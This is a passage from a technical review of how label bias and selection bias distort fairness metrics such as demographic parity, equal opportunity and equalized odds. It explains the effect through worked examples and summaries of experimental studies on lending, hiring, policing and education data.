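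Liao and Naghizadeh tested the predictions on three datasets, treating the existing records as true and then adding errors. The first was a set of FICO credit scores, in which 76% of white borrowers and 34% of Black borrowers repay. When they lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers, the gaps under demographic parity and equal opportunity stayed small, while the gap in false positive rates rose from below 1 percentage point to about 4. Equalized odds includes the false positive rate but was also little affected, because the true positive rate happened to determine the cut-offs that satisfied both of its conditions. A firm with no fairness constraint would have stopped lending to Black borrowers at fairly low levels of bias, and every constraint prevented that.

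The other two datasets were Adult, which records whether people earn over $50,000, and German, which records credit risk. The disadvantaged groups were women in Adult and people under 30 in German. Liao and Naghizadeh fitted a straight line to show how the gap on the original labels changed with the amount of label flipping. A slope of 0.5 means that flipping another tenth of the relevant labels adds about 5 points to the gap.

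| Constraint | Adult, harsh labels for women | Adult, generous labels for men | German, harsh labels for under-30s | German, generous labels for over-30s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | 0.001 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| Equal true positive rates | 0.019 | 0.544 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.187 | 0.003 |
| Equalized odds | 0.056 | 0.575 | 0.131 | 0.166 |

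Demographic parity held in every column. The second column confirms the theory most clearly, because generous labels for men caused large violations of equal opportunity. The first column agrees with the theory, but the difference between 0.019 and 0.059 is small. The last column is an exception to the theory, which predicts that generous labels should upset equal opportunity there too. Liao and Naghizadeh explain that unqualified people over 30 made up only 15.2% of the German data, so there were few labels to flip, and that both groups' true positive rates were already high, at 92% and 85%.

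They also simulated 100,000 applicants and understated the scores of qualified people in the disadvantaged group. As predicted, requiring equal false positive rates still worked, and the other two constraints failed. Equal opportunity was more sensitive to this error than demographic parity, the opposite of their result for harsh labels.

These results support choosing a metric to suit the suspected error, but like Favier and colleagues' model, they assume that label errors occur at random within a group. Liao and Naghizadeh also acknowledge that the records they treated as true probably contain biases.

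### Can a constraint undo the bias?

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under some conditions, a developer who trains on biased labels and requires equal opportunity on those labels will get the model that is most accurate on the true labels. The developer does not need to know how many labels are wrong.

Their setting has an advantaged group A with correct labels and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share r of the population. Even the best possible model is wrong about any given person with probability η, because features never predict perfectly. Assessors then mislabel each qualified member of group B as unqualified with probability ν. When these label errors are the only bias, the condition simplifies to

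2 × r × ν × (1 − η) < 1 − 2η

Suppose the best model is wrong about 20% of people and the groups are the same size. If assessors mislabel more than 37.5% of group B's qualified members as unqualified, minimizing recorded errors produces a model that rejects everyone in group B, because most of the group's promising applicants are then labelled unqualified. Adding the equal opportunity constraint produces the best model as long as the mislabelled share is below 75%, or below 100% if group B makes up only a quarter of the population.

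The constraint helps because group A's labels are correct. A model that rejected everyone in group B would also have to reject all the qualified people in group A, which would add many errors on correct labels. Beyond the 75% limit, the model with the fewest recorded errors rejects everybody. The best model also satisfies the constraint, because random label errors leave its measured true positive rate unchanged. It would not satisfy equalized odds, because mislabelled people inflate its measured false positive rate in group B.

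Blum and Stangl also dismiss demographic parity, but their counterexample involves people missing from the data. Sharma and Deshpande later worked out the exact conditions under which demographic parity works. When the bias affects only the labels, these conditions reduce to the same inequality as for equal opportunity, so the two constraints work equally well.

The assumptions are demanding. The best models must accept equal shares of the two groups and be wrong equally often, which implies equal base rates. There must be enough data to ignore sampling error, and the assessors' mistakes must be random among group B's qualified members. Sharma and Deshpande relax one assumption by letting some people be harder to predict than others, but they keep the random mislabelling. That assumption matters because the model that rejected everyone with a foreign diploma satisfied equal opportunity on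 the recorded labels while wrongly rejecting more than half of group B's qualified people. The constraint would have given the developer no reason to change it. Wang and colleagues found in experiments that enforcing equal opportunity while ignoring group-dependent errors could leave a model unable to distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones.

### Errors that follow a person's features

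*Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023) sorts label errors into those that are purely random, those that depend on the true label, and those that depend on the person's features too. The last class includes both errors that depend only on group membership and errors that depend on other features. Someone checking equal opportunity needs to separate these two, because the first can leave the metric accurate, while the second can make a model pass when it should fail.

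Label errors that depend only on group can still make a model unfair. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) flipped some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels, trained models with no fairness constraint, and measured the gap in true positive rates between groups on unflipped test labels. They also measured how well the other features predicted a person's group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

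| Dataset and groups | How well features reveal group | Gap with no flips | Gap with 20% flipped | Gap with all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

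The label flips did the most damage where features revealed the group, because the model could then learn a harsher rule for that group. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, the flips affected both groups' true positive rates, so the gap between them changed less. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports the same pattern in medical images after mislabelling 25% of one group's positive cases. The flips in these experiments are random within the group, so equal opportunity can still detect the harm to the model. An auditor whose test labels had 20% of such flips would still measure roughly the right gap in true positive rates.

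Label errors are more dangerous when they are correlated with features within a group. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give the example of neighbourhood in a model that predicts crime from arrest records. Where someone lives may be only weakly related to whether they will offend but strongly related to whether police will arrest them. Adding neighbourhood to the model then improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime. They show that a developer should leave out a feature if, after accounting for the other features, it is related in opposite directions to the recorded label and the true outcome. Applying this rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which developers usually lack.

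*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) has unusually good evidence about such errors because it uses UK Biobank, a large health study that tested every participant's blood on enrolment, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. The paper compares the test results with the medical records of 186,449 people. Among people with blood values in the diabetic range, 19% had no record of diabetes. The equivalent figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. A single abnormal value is not a diagnosis, so not all of these missing records are mistakes by doctors, but a model trained on the records would treat all of these people as healthy.

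Some people were much more likely than others to lack a record. Jeong and colleagues used features such as age and recent contact with doctors to predict who would have one. Among people with blood values in the diabetes range, 20% of those in the lowest tenth of predicted likelihood had a record, compared with 98% of those in the highest tenth. Models trained on the records can learn this pattern. When the task was to choose which undiagnosed people to test, models trained on the records identified 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range values than models trained on the blood results.

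An auditor who calculates a true positive rate from recorded cases is looking mainly at people whom doctors tend to diagnose, and a model trained on the same records will probably be good at finding those people. If one group has more members whom doctors tend to miss, its measured rate will be too high, and the model could pass an audit it should fail. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* also warns that repairing a model to close a gap measured with such labels could widen the real one.

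Records can also miss more cases in advantaged groups. Among people with unrecorded anaemia-range values, doctors recorded the condition within five years more often in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived, by 11 percentage points, and more often in non-white than in white participants, by 14 points. Differences in severity did not explain these gaps. An auditor who assumed that records always miss more cases in disadvantaged groups would have corrected the labels in the wrong direction.

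## What goes wrong when the sample does not represent the population?

Selection bias can distort even demographic parity, which uses no labels, because an acceptance rate is a share of the people in the file.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and half the applicants in each group are qualified. The employer's model would accept 500 people from group A and 300 from group B, so the true ratio of acceptance rates is 0.6. But before the applications were put into a dataset, screeners discarded 400 from group B because the applicants had foreign diplomas. The model would have rejected all 400. The dataset therefore contains 300 people from group B whom the model accepts and 300 whom it rejects. The measured acceptance rate is 50% in both groups, so the model passes demographic parity.

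If 200 of the 400 missing people were qualified, the other metrics pass too:

| | Group A | Group B, true | Group B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, model accepts | 400 | 240 | 240 |
| Qualified, model rejects | 100 | 260 | 60 |
| Unqualified, model accepts | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Unqualified, model rejects | 400 | 440 | 240 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 48% | 80% |
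| False positive rate | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Only the pass on predictive parity is correct, because everyone the model accepts is in the file. The distortion in the acceptance rate follows a simple rule:

measured odds of acceptance = true odds of acceptance × (chance that someone the model accepts is in the file / chance that someone it rejects is in the file)

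For group B, the true odds are 3 to 7 and the bracket is 1 divided by 3/7, so the measured odds are 1 to 1. In the earlier recruitment agency case, the file was missing people whom the model accepts, so the measured rate was too low.

### How people go missing

The effect on each metric depends on why people are missing:

| Who enters the file | Acceptance rates | True and false positive rates | Positive predictive value | Calibration |
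|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of each group | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable |
| Depends only on group and true label | Can mislead | Reliable | Can mislead | Can mislead |
| Depends only on group and features the model uses | Can mislead | Can mislead | Can mislead | Reliable if the score makes full use of them |
| Depends on features and true label, as self-selection can | Can mislead | Can mislead | Can mislead | Can mislead |
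| Everyone, but with outcomes only for people accepted in the past | Reliable | Can mislead | Reliable for the past decisions | Depends on how the decision-maker chose |

Under-recording a group at random does the least harm. If a clerk lost 700 of group B's 1,000 applications at random, the model would still accept about 30% of the rest. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports experiments in which removing members of one group at random did not affect any fairness metric, apart from degenerate cases. Random loss only makes the estimate less precise, so a low headcount for one group does not by itself show that a metric is biased.

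When inclusion in the data depends only on group and true label, the qualified people in the data are still a random sample of their group's qualified people, so the measured true positive rate is right. The same holds for unqualified people and the false positive rate. Acceptance rates change because the data has the wrong mix of qualified and unqualified people.

Self-selection is harder to deal with because people have their own reasons for applying or staying away. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives the example of loan applicants who go elsewhere. If creditworthy people have better alternatives, the applicants who remain may be less likely to repay than their recorded features suggest.

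The last column of the table draws on *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025). They show that the best possible score for each group stays calibrated when inclusion in the sample depends only on group and features. If inclusion depends only on the true label, a given score is wrong by the same amount in every group, so calibration across groups still holds, although a score of 0.7 no longer means a 70% chance. If inclusion depends on both label and group, the same score can mean different things for different groups. In one of their simulations, the sample included 80% of the people without the outcome, but only 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. A score of 0.5 learned from that sample would correspond to a true rate of 62% in the first group and 76% in the second.

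The last row describes selective labels, such as the lender's missing repayment outcomes for people it rejected. Courts have the same problem because they learn whether defendants return for trial only if they release them. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system then come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve. A lender that keeps every application can still measure demographic parity. But if it checks equal opportunity only among the people it accepted, it will always pass, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves. Everyone in the check was accepted, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group.

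### Why a fair model can fail demographic parity

The finding by Favier and colleagues that a truly fair model can show a gap in the file follows from their odds formula for selection bias. Because they assume that inclusion depends only on group and true label, Bayes' rule gives, within one group,

P(qualified | features, in file) = P(in file | qualified) × P(qualified | features) / P(in file | features)

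The same equation holds with "unqualified" in place of "qualified". Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominator, which leaves

recorded odds = true odds × δ, where δ = P(in file | qualified) / P(in file | unqualified)

The multiplier δ is the same for people with any given features and for the group as a whole.

Suppose group B has 500 applicants with long experience, 80% of them qualified, and 500 with short experience, 20% of them qualified. The file contains every unqualified person but only half of the qualified ones, so δ is 0.5:

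| Group B | True qualified / unqualified | True odds | Recorded qualified / unqualified | Recorded odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long experience | 400 / 100 | 4 | 200 / 100 | 2 |
| Short experience | 100 / 400 | 1/4 | 50 / 400 | 1/8 |
| Everyone | 500 / 500 | 1 | 250 / 500 | 1/2 |

A model that scored people by their true chance of being qualified would give 80% to those with long experience and 20% to the others. Its average score would be 50% across all of group B's applicants but 44% across the 750 in the file, because most of the qualified people missing from the file had long experience. If group A has the same mix of applicants and a complete file, its average is 50%, so the groups' average scores differ by 6 points in the file even though they are equal across all applicants.

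Favier and colleagues give the general version in Theorem 6.4. The average true score of the people in the file is too low if qualified people are less likely than unqualified people to enter it, and too high if they are more likely. This holds unless the features carry no information about who is qualified. Theorem 6.5 applies this result to two groups with equal true base rates. If selection works against qualified people in only one group, the fair model's gap does not shrink to zero as the file grows. If it works against qualified people in both groups, the distortions might cancel out, but they are not guaranteed to.

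As in the recruitment agency case, forcing the gap to zero makes the model less fair. If the employer accepts everyone with long experience, it accepts half of each group in reality but only 40% of group B's file. Accepting enough group B members with short experience to reach 50% in the file would raise the group's real acceptance rate to 58%. Favier and colleagues use the theorems to explain why models trained to equalize acceptance rates had overshot in earlier simulations with deliberately added selection bias.

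An existing repair method called "reweighing" fits this type of bias better. It weights each record by group and label so that the groups have equal base rates before training starts. Favier and colleagues show that this reverses the odds formula if the pooled file has the right overall share of qualified people. In the example, that share would be 43% instead of 50%, so reweighing would equalize the groups' base rates at the wrong level.

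The theorems do not cover the screeners in the first example. Those screeners looked at diplomas, so two equally qualified people in group B had different chances of entering the file.

### Models adjusted on past acceptances

Developers often have outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision-maker accepted, and they use this data to adjust a model for fairness. Kallus and Zhou studied what happens when an organisation then uses the model on everyone. They examined an adjustment by Hardt and colleagues that gives each group its own cut-off score to equalise true positive rates in the available data.

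The check can fail if past lenders were stricter with group B. The creditworthy people from group B in the file then have unusually high scores, because lenders turned away others who were just as likely to repay but looked weaker on paper. A cut-off that accepts 80% of the creditworthy people from each group in the file will accept a smaller share of those in the population. If the real rates are 75% in group A and 60% in group B, the check shows no gap although the real gap is 15 points. Kallus and Zhou call this residual unfairness. They prove that it hurts the group that past decision-makers treated more harshly, as long as the difference in treatment is large enough over the relevant range of scores.

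One simulation of 100,000 loan applicants covered every pair of cut-offs that gave the two groups equal true positive rates among approved borrowers. Whenever that shared rate was between 58% and 95%, the adjusted model disadvantaged the same group in the full population.

Kallus and Zhou also used records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped about 600,000 people in 2011 and found no evidence of a crime in around 90% of stops. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and imagined that police would use it to choose whom to stop. They adjusted the model so that it targeted the same share of innocent people in every racial group in the stop records, then estimated those shares for the whole city.

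| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Adjusted for equal opportunity | Adjusted for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the stop records | 11% | 14% |
| White, citywide | 11% | 15% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% |

The citywide figures come from weighting the stop records to match the population of each police precinct by race. This assumes that, within a precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble everyone else in their other recorded features. That is doubtful, since those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion. The results are good evidence that rates that are equal in the stop records may not be equal across the city, but the exact percentages are less certain.

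Which group is harmed also depends on exactly who is left out of the sample. In data on credit card holders, Kallus and Zhou removed the 10% with the lowest incomes and found that models adjusted on the rest disadvantaged younger people over a range of cut-offs. When they instead removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the models disadvantaged older people.

Weighting can correct a metric if an organisation knows the features of the population it cares about and if, among people with the same features, inclusion in the sample does not depend on the outcome. The sample must also include some people of every kind in that population. The employer whose screeners discarded every application with a foreign diploma has no records of those applicants to weight more heavily.

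### Filling in the missing outcomes

A lender that has kept its rejected applications can predict which of those people would have repaid and include the predictions in its fairness check. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that the resulting error depends on how many people the lender rejects as well as on how good the predictions are. For the gap between two groups' shares of creditworthy people, the formula is

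measured gap = true gap + (A's rejection rate × A's prediction error) − (B's rejection rate × B's prediction error)

Suppose the predictions overstate the repayment rate by 10 percentage points among rejected people in both groups, and the lender rejects 20% of group A and 60% of group B. The estimated share of creditworthy people is then 2 points too high in group A and 6 points too high in group B. The measured gap between the groups is off by 4 points, even though the error among rejected people is the same in both.

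The paper proposes a lending method that estimates these errors from similar people it has accepted, and accepts enough borderline applicants to keep the estimates reliable. In a simulation based on credit scores, a lender that sought only profit had a 38-point gap in true positive rates. Three fairness methods that checked only accepted people had similar gaps of 30, 37 and 41 points. The new method reduced the gap to 3 points, compared with 5 points for a method given every true label. However, the new method was less profitable. Lenders started with 1,000 units of money, and over time the profit-only lender held 1,625 on average, compared with 1,246 for the new method. In a simulation of school admissions, which measured the gap between groups' exam pass rates, no method reached the target of 5 points. The new method's gap was 12 points, compared with 15 for the profit-only method.

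Accepting borderline applicants was less helpful in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*. The paper simulates a lender over ten quarters. The lender knows everyone's outcome in the first quarter, but afterwards learns the outcomes only of people it approves. Of the five lending methods compared, one learns only from approved loans, three also lend to some uncertain applicants to learn about them, and the fifth accounts for the expected gains and losses from people it rejects. As the bias in the recorded outcomes increased, the fifth method had smaller fairness gaps and higher profits, while the other four gave similar results. Without any bias, the fifth method earned slightly less.

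The two papers may differ because extra lending helps only if it reveals true outcomes. If the lender records repayment in a biased way, more loans will produce more records with the same bias. Lending to only some of the applicants whose repayment is uncertain can also give two similar people different decisions, which, according to the paper, could break discrimination law.

Developers can sometimes improve a model without guessing the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider every set of outcomes that the rejected people could have had. They test whether, under any of those sets, the current model makes the best available trade-off between accuracy in each group and demographic parity. If it never does, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no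 less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could help in US employment cases, where a court may ask whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied the method to real data.

### Whole organisations and their parts

Even with complete data, an auditor can reach different conclusions by comparing groups at different levels. The classic example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university overall admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, but most departments showed no such gap and some favoured women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

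Suppose one department admits 60% of men and 65% of women, and another admits 20% of men and 25% of women. If 800 of 1,000 men but 200 of 1,000 women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 52% of men and 33% of women. An auditor who sees one department's records would conclude that women have a small advantage, while one who sees only the university's totals would conclude that they have a large disadvantage. Which comparison matters depends partly on whether the departments' different admission rates are fair. If the university gives too few places to subjects that women tend to choose, comparing men and women within departments will miss the problem.

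Overall parity can also hide disparities between groups. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes an audit of seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses another company's software to search for and shortlist candidates. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but the audit found substantial underlying disparities. The agency also lacked key information about how the software matched candidates to jobs, which makes it harder to tell whom the software leaves out before the agency's staff make a decision.

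## Which metrics detect bias that experimenters put into the data?

To test whether a metric detects bias, an experimenter can treat a dataset as correct, add a bias of known type and size, and see how the metric changes.

### An early test with two kinds of bias

Hinnefeld and colleagues started with records on 129,993 US citizens. Each person had a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services. The researchers treated this score as the truth. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as positive, 54% of the 119,340 white people and 12% of the 10,653 Black people were positive.

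Experiment A used only the records of white people and assigned each person a race at random, which produced two equal-sized groups with equal base rates. Experiment B left the records unchanged, so the base rates differed by 42 points.

They then added bias in two ways. For label bias, they labeled white people positive if they scored at least 0.3, but Black people only if they scored at least 0.7. For selection bias, they kept 80% of the white people who scored at least 0.5, 20% of the other white people, and every Black person. In Experiment B, this selection raised the share of positives among white people in the data from 54% to 82% and left the share among Black people at 12%.

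Each experiment used four datasets: one with neither bias, one with each bias alone, and one with both. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, on part of each dataset. They then calculated six metrics on the rest, which contained the same bias. Four of these metrics were the difference in average predictions, the ratio of acceptance rates, the gap in true positive rates, and the gap in false positive rates.

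The fifth, **difference in residuals**, measures whether the model is more generous to one group than to the other, relative to the labels:

(B's average prediction − B's recorded base rate) − (A's average prediction − A's recorded base rate)

The employer's model, which had learned to reject people with foreign diplomas, accepted 29% of group B and 45% of group A. The file recorded 30% of group B and 50% of group A as qualified. Subtracting these base rates from the acceptance rates gives −1 point for group B and −5 points for group A, a difference of 4 points in group B's favour. Using group B's true base rate of 50% instead would give a difference of 16 points against group B. A model that copies its labels always scores zero on this metric, even if the labels are wrong.

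The sixth, **normalized mutual information**, measures how much a person's group reveals about the model's decision:

NMI = Σ p(d, g) × log[p(d, g) / (p(d) × p(g))] / √(H(d) × H(g))

Here d is the decision, g is the group, and the sum covers every combination of the two. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p × log p. The metric is 0 if knowing the group does not help predict the decision and 1 if the decision can be predicted perfectly from the group. It uses no labels and does not show which group the model favours. Its values are also hard to interpret. For example, a lender that accepts 56% of one group and 44% of an equally large second group scores only 0.01.

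In Experiment A, all six metrics correctly showed the least bias in the dataset with no added bias. All except difference in residuals showed the most bias in the dataset with both label bias and selection bias. Most were about equally sensitive to the two types, but difference in residuals was more sensitive to label bias and the gap in false positive rates was more sensitive to selection bias.

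The metrics did worse in Experiment B. Most reacted to selection bias but barely to label bias. All six also indicated significant bias in the dataset with no added bias, and difference in residuals did not rank that dataset as the least biased.

The reaction to label bias may have been weak partly because the stricter cut-off could change few Black people's labels in Experiment B. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 can only affect people who scored at least 0.5. They made up 54% of each group in Experiment A, but only 12% of Black people in Experiment B.

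Hinnefeld and colleagues say the metrics flagged bias in the unaltered data because they cannot distinguish bias from a legitimate difference in base rates. This explains the demographic parity result well, since a model that copied the unaltered labels would have a ratio of 0.22. It is less convincing for equal opportunity, because a perfect model passes that metric whatever the base rates. If the labels are correct, a gap in true positive rates means that the model misses a larger share of the qualified people in one group. This can happen without any bias in the data, for example if the features predict less well for that group.

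The study used one confidential dataset, so outsiders cannot repeat it, and it tested each bias at only one strength. An earlier model had produced the scores, which may therefore already contain biases. The researchers reply that their conclusions apply wherever the truth has similar imbalances. They report the results only in charts. Five of the six metrics have no accepted threshold, so the researchers mostly compare datasets with each other, which a practitioner with only one dataset cannot do.

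Experiments A and B differ in more than their base rates. The groups are equal in size in A but very unequal in B, and assigning race at random removed any link between race and people's other features. So the study can't show which of these differences made label bias harder to detect.

### Scoring the same model twice

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, kept an unaltered copy of their test data, so they could score each model on both a biased and a fair test set. They used four datasets on whether students passed a course, and treated boys and men as the disadvantaged group:

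| Dataset | Students | Boys or men | Passed | Gap in pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | 41% | 85% | 5.7 points |
| StudentBalanced | 532 | 50% | 81% | 0 points |
| OULADstem | 7,040 | 82% | 48% | 2.5 points |
| OULADsocial | 7,632 | 12% | 49% | 2.6 points |

StudentBalanced is the Student dataset with some of the girls who passed removed at random. The two OULAD datasets come from online courses at the Open University, one in science and technology and one in social science.

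To add label bias, they lowered the scores of the disadvantaged group and then applied the usual pass mark:

biased score = true score − β × half the range of scores + random noise

The noise applies to everyone, but the penalty applies only to the disadvantaged group. If grades range from 0 to 20, setting β at 0.3 takes 3 marks off every boy's grade. Without the noise, a boy with 12 would then fall below the pass mark of 10, while a boy with 15 would still pass.

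They added selection bias in three ways:

- Random selection removes members of the disadvantaged group at random.
- Self-selection also removes members of the disadvantaged group, but is more likely to remove those with low scores. It represents, for example, women who apply for jobs in male-dominated fields only if they are very well qualified.
- Malicious selection removes members of the disadvantaged group who passed and members of the advantaged group who failed, as someone might do to exaggerate the difference between them.

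For each type, they created datasets with increasingly strong bias. They trained a neural network, a decision tree and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and also tried eight methods of making the models fairer. They measured accuracy, demographic parity, equalized odds and two metrics that do not compare groups.

**Balanced conditioned consistency** measures whether similar people get the same decision. For each person, it finds the five people with the most similar features, ignoring the protected attribute, and calculates

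1 − |person's decision − average decision for the five|

where acceptance is 1 and rejection is 0. The metric is the average of these values, with any value below 0.8 replaced by zero. In practice, a person adds to the score only if at least four of the five got the same decision. Higher scores are better.

The **generalized entropy index** measures how unequally a model distributes benefits between individuals. A person's benefit b is the decision minus the label plus 1, so it is 1 for a correct decision, 2 for a wrong acceptance and 0 for a wrong rejection. With the setting that Legast and colleagues chose, the index for N people is

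1 / (2N) × Σ [(b / average benefit)² − 1]

An index of zero means everyone benefits equally. If a model judges eight of ten people correctly, wrongly accepts one and wrongly rejects one, the index is 0.10. If it instead wrongly rejects two, the index rises to 0.125.

The table shows how the scores on the biased test sets compared with the scores on the fair ones:

| Metric | Uses labels? | With label bias | With selection bias |
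|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Distorted | Distorted |
| Demographic parity | No | Unchanged | Distorted |
| Consistency | No | Unchanged | Distorted, but less |
| Equalized odds | Yes | Distorted | Distorted, but less |
| Entropy index | Yes | Always too low | Distorted |

The two "unchanged" results follow from the formulas, which contain no labels. The entropy index was too low because it counted many wrong rejections as correct. If a boy deserved to pass but the biased file lists him as failing, a model that rejects him appears to be correct.

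Selection bias distorted all five metrics, but label bias caused the largest errors. Self-selection made demographic parity look better than it was, because the disadvantaged students left in the test set were unusually strong and the model accepted more of them. Malicious selection made demographic parity look worse than it was.

Even random selection affected all five metrics. This seems to conflict with *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, which reports that removing people at random made no difference to fairness metrics except in degenerate cases. One likely reason is that accuracy, consistency and the entropy index are calculated over everyone in the test set, so they can change when one group shrinks. Another is sampling error. Legast and colleagues split the data into five parts for these tests, so removing 90% of the boys from StudentBalanced would leave about five in each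 test set.

Sampling error may also explain why malicious selection affected equalized odds. Within each group, this selection removes people only according to their true label, which leaves the expected true and false positive rates unchanged, as the previous section showed.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Two studies point to different conclusions about demographic parity, but they made different comparisons. Hinnefeld and colleagues tested whether a metric changes when they add bias to the data. They found that most metrics barely reacted to label bias when base rates differed, which suggests that even demographic parity is a poor test for label bias. Legast and colleagues tested whether the metric gives the right value for a particular model. They found that label bias did not distort demographic parity at all, which suggests that it is a good test.

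The example of the employer with harsh assessors shows how the results can differ. In the first case below, the assessors make random errors and the model's decisions stay the same. In the second, the model learns to reject the people the assessors mislabelled. The figures are gaps between the groups, in percentage points.

| | Trained and tested on true labels | Trained and tested on biased labels | Trained on biased labels, tested on true labels |
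|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors: demographic parity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random errors: equalized odds | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Learned errors: demographic parity | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Learned errors: equalized odds | 0 | 3 | 32 |

Hinnefeld and colleagues compared models, as in the first two columns, while Legast and colleagues compared test sets, as in the last two. When the errors are random, equalized odds changes sharply in response to the bias, which is a false alarm, while demographic parity correctly stays the same. When the errors are learned, demographic parity correctly changes, but equalized odds hardly does and fails to show a gap of 32 points.

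A metric that changed little in Experiment B was therefore not necessarily wrong. For demographic parity, a small change means that the model's acceptance rates changed little. For equal opportunity, it could mean either that the model still treated qualified people similarly or that the biased labels hid a change. Hinnefeld and colleagues did not score those models on unbiased labels, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

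The studies' data also differed in the size of the gap in true base rates, which was at most 5.7 points in Legast and colleagues' datasets and 42 in Experiment B. Their result that label bias leaves demographic parity unchanged would still hold with a larger gap, because it follows from the metric's formula. But a correct value would be harder to interpret, since the model's acceptance rates could differ for legitimate reasons.

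### Repairs that look good on biased data

Developers often use fairness metrics to decide whether a repair has worked. Legast and colleagues show that a biased test set can reverse the ranking of repairs.

In OULADstem with label bias, the two repairs that did best on fair data looked poor on biased data in both accuracy and equalized odds. Three others looked good on biased data but made the model much less accurate on fair data. When a repaired model makes the right decisions, they must differ from the wrong labels, so testing against those labels counts the model's improvements as errors.

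Selection bias caused a similar problem for demographic parity. Under malicious selection, a fair model still shows a gap on the biased test set because the set contains too few successful men. Methods that closed this gap made the model unfair to women in the full population. The methods that worked best on fair data left the measured gap almost unchanged.

The eight methods work as follows:

- Reweighing weights the training records to equalize base rates, as in the previous section.
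- Massaging changes some training labels near the decision boundary until the groups' base rates are equal.
- Unawareness removes the protected attribute from the model's inputs.
- Equalized odds post-processing changes some of the model's decisions at random to equalize error rates.
- Calibrated equalized odds replaces some people's predictions with their group's average, to bring error rates closer while keeping scores calibrated.
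- Reject option classification changes the decisions about which the model is least confident, and only in favour of the disadvantaged group. Legast and colleagues tested three versions, which aim for demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal average odds. The last averages the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
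| Reweighing | Helped | Nearly restored fair results | Nearly restored fair results |
| Massaging | Helped | Added significant unfairness | Added significant unfairness |
| Unawareness | Helped | Nearly restored fair results | Nearly restored fair results |
| Equalized odds post-processing | No help or some harm | No help or some harm | No help or some harm |
| Calibrated equalized odds | No help or some harm | Added significant unfairness | Added significant unfairness |
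| Reject option, demographic parity | Nearly restored fair results | Added significant unfairness | Added significant unfairness |
| Reject option, equal opportunity | Mixed | Mixed | Added significant unfairness |
| Reject option, average odds | Mixed | Mixed | No help or some harm |

These overall judgements are for random forests scored on fair data. Results varied with the dataset and the strength of the bias; for example, unawareness and reweighing could reduce accuracy when label bias was strong. The judgements exclude the original Student dataset because its groups had different pass rates.

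The effect of the reject option method that aims for demographic parity depends on the type of bias. Label bias does not distort the method's target, and the method can reverse wrong rejections. Under self-selection, the disadvantaged group already looks too successful in the data, and the method makes the imbalance worse because it can change decisions only in that group's favour.

Unawareness did well here because men and women had almost the same pass rates in the original data. Legast and colleagues expect it to do worse where other features are more closely related to the protected attribute, since a model could use those features to work out a person's group.

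### Does fairness reduce accuracy?

Biased test labels can also make fairness appear to reduce accuracy. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested this in *Unlocking Fairness* with simulated data and COMPAS records. They treated the recorded reoffending labels in COMPAS as true and added biased versions of them. They also removed some records from one version of the test data so that the groups had equal base rates.

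Models with more equal acceptance rates were less accurate when measured against the biased labels, but more accurate when measured against the original labels. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) reports the same reversal on a dataset of school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. The methods that seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on biased labels did worse on unbiased ones.

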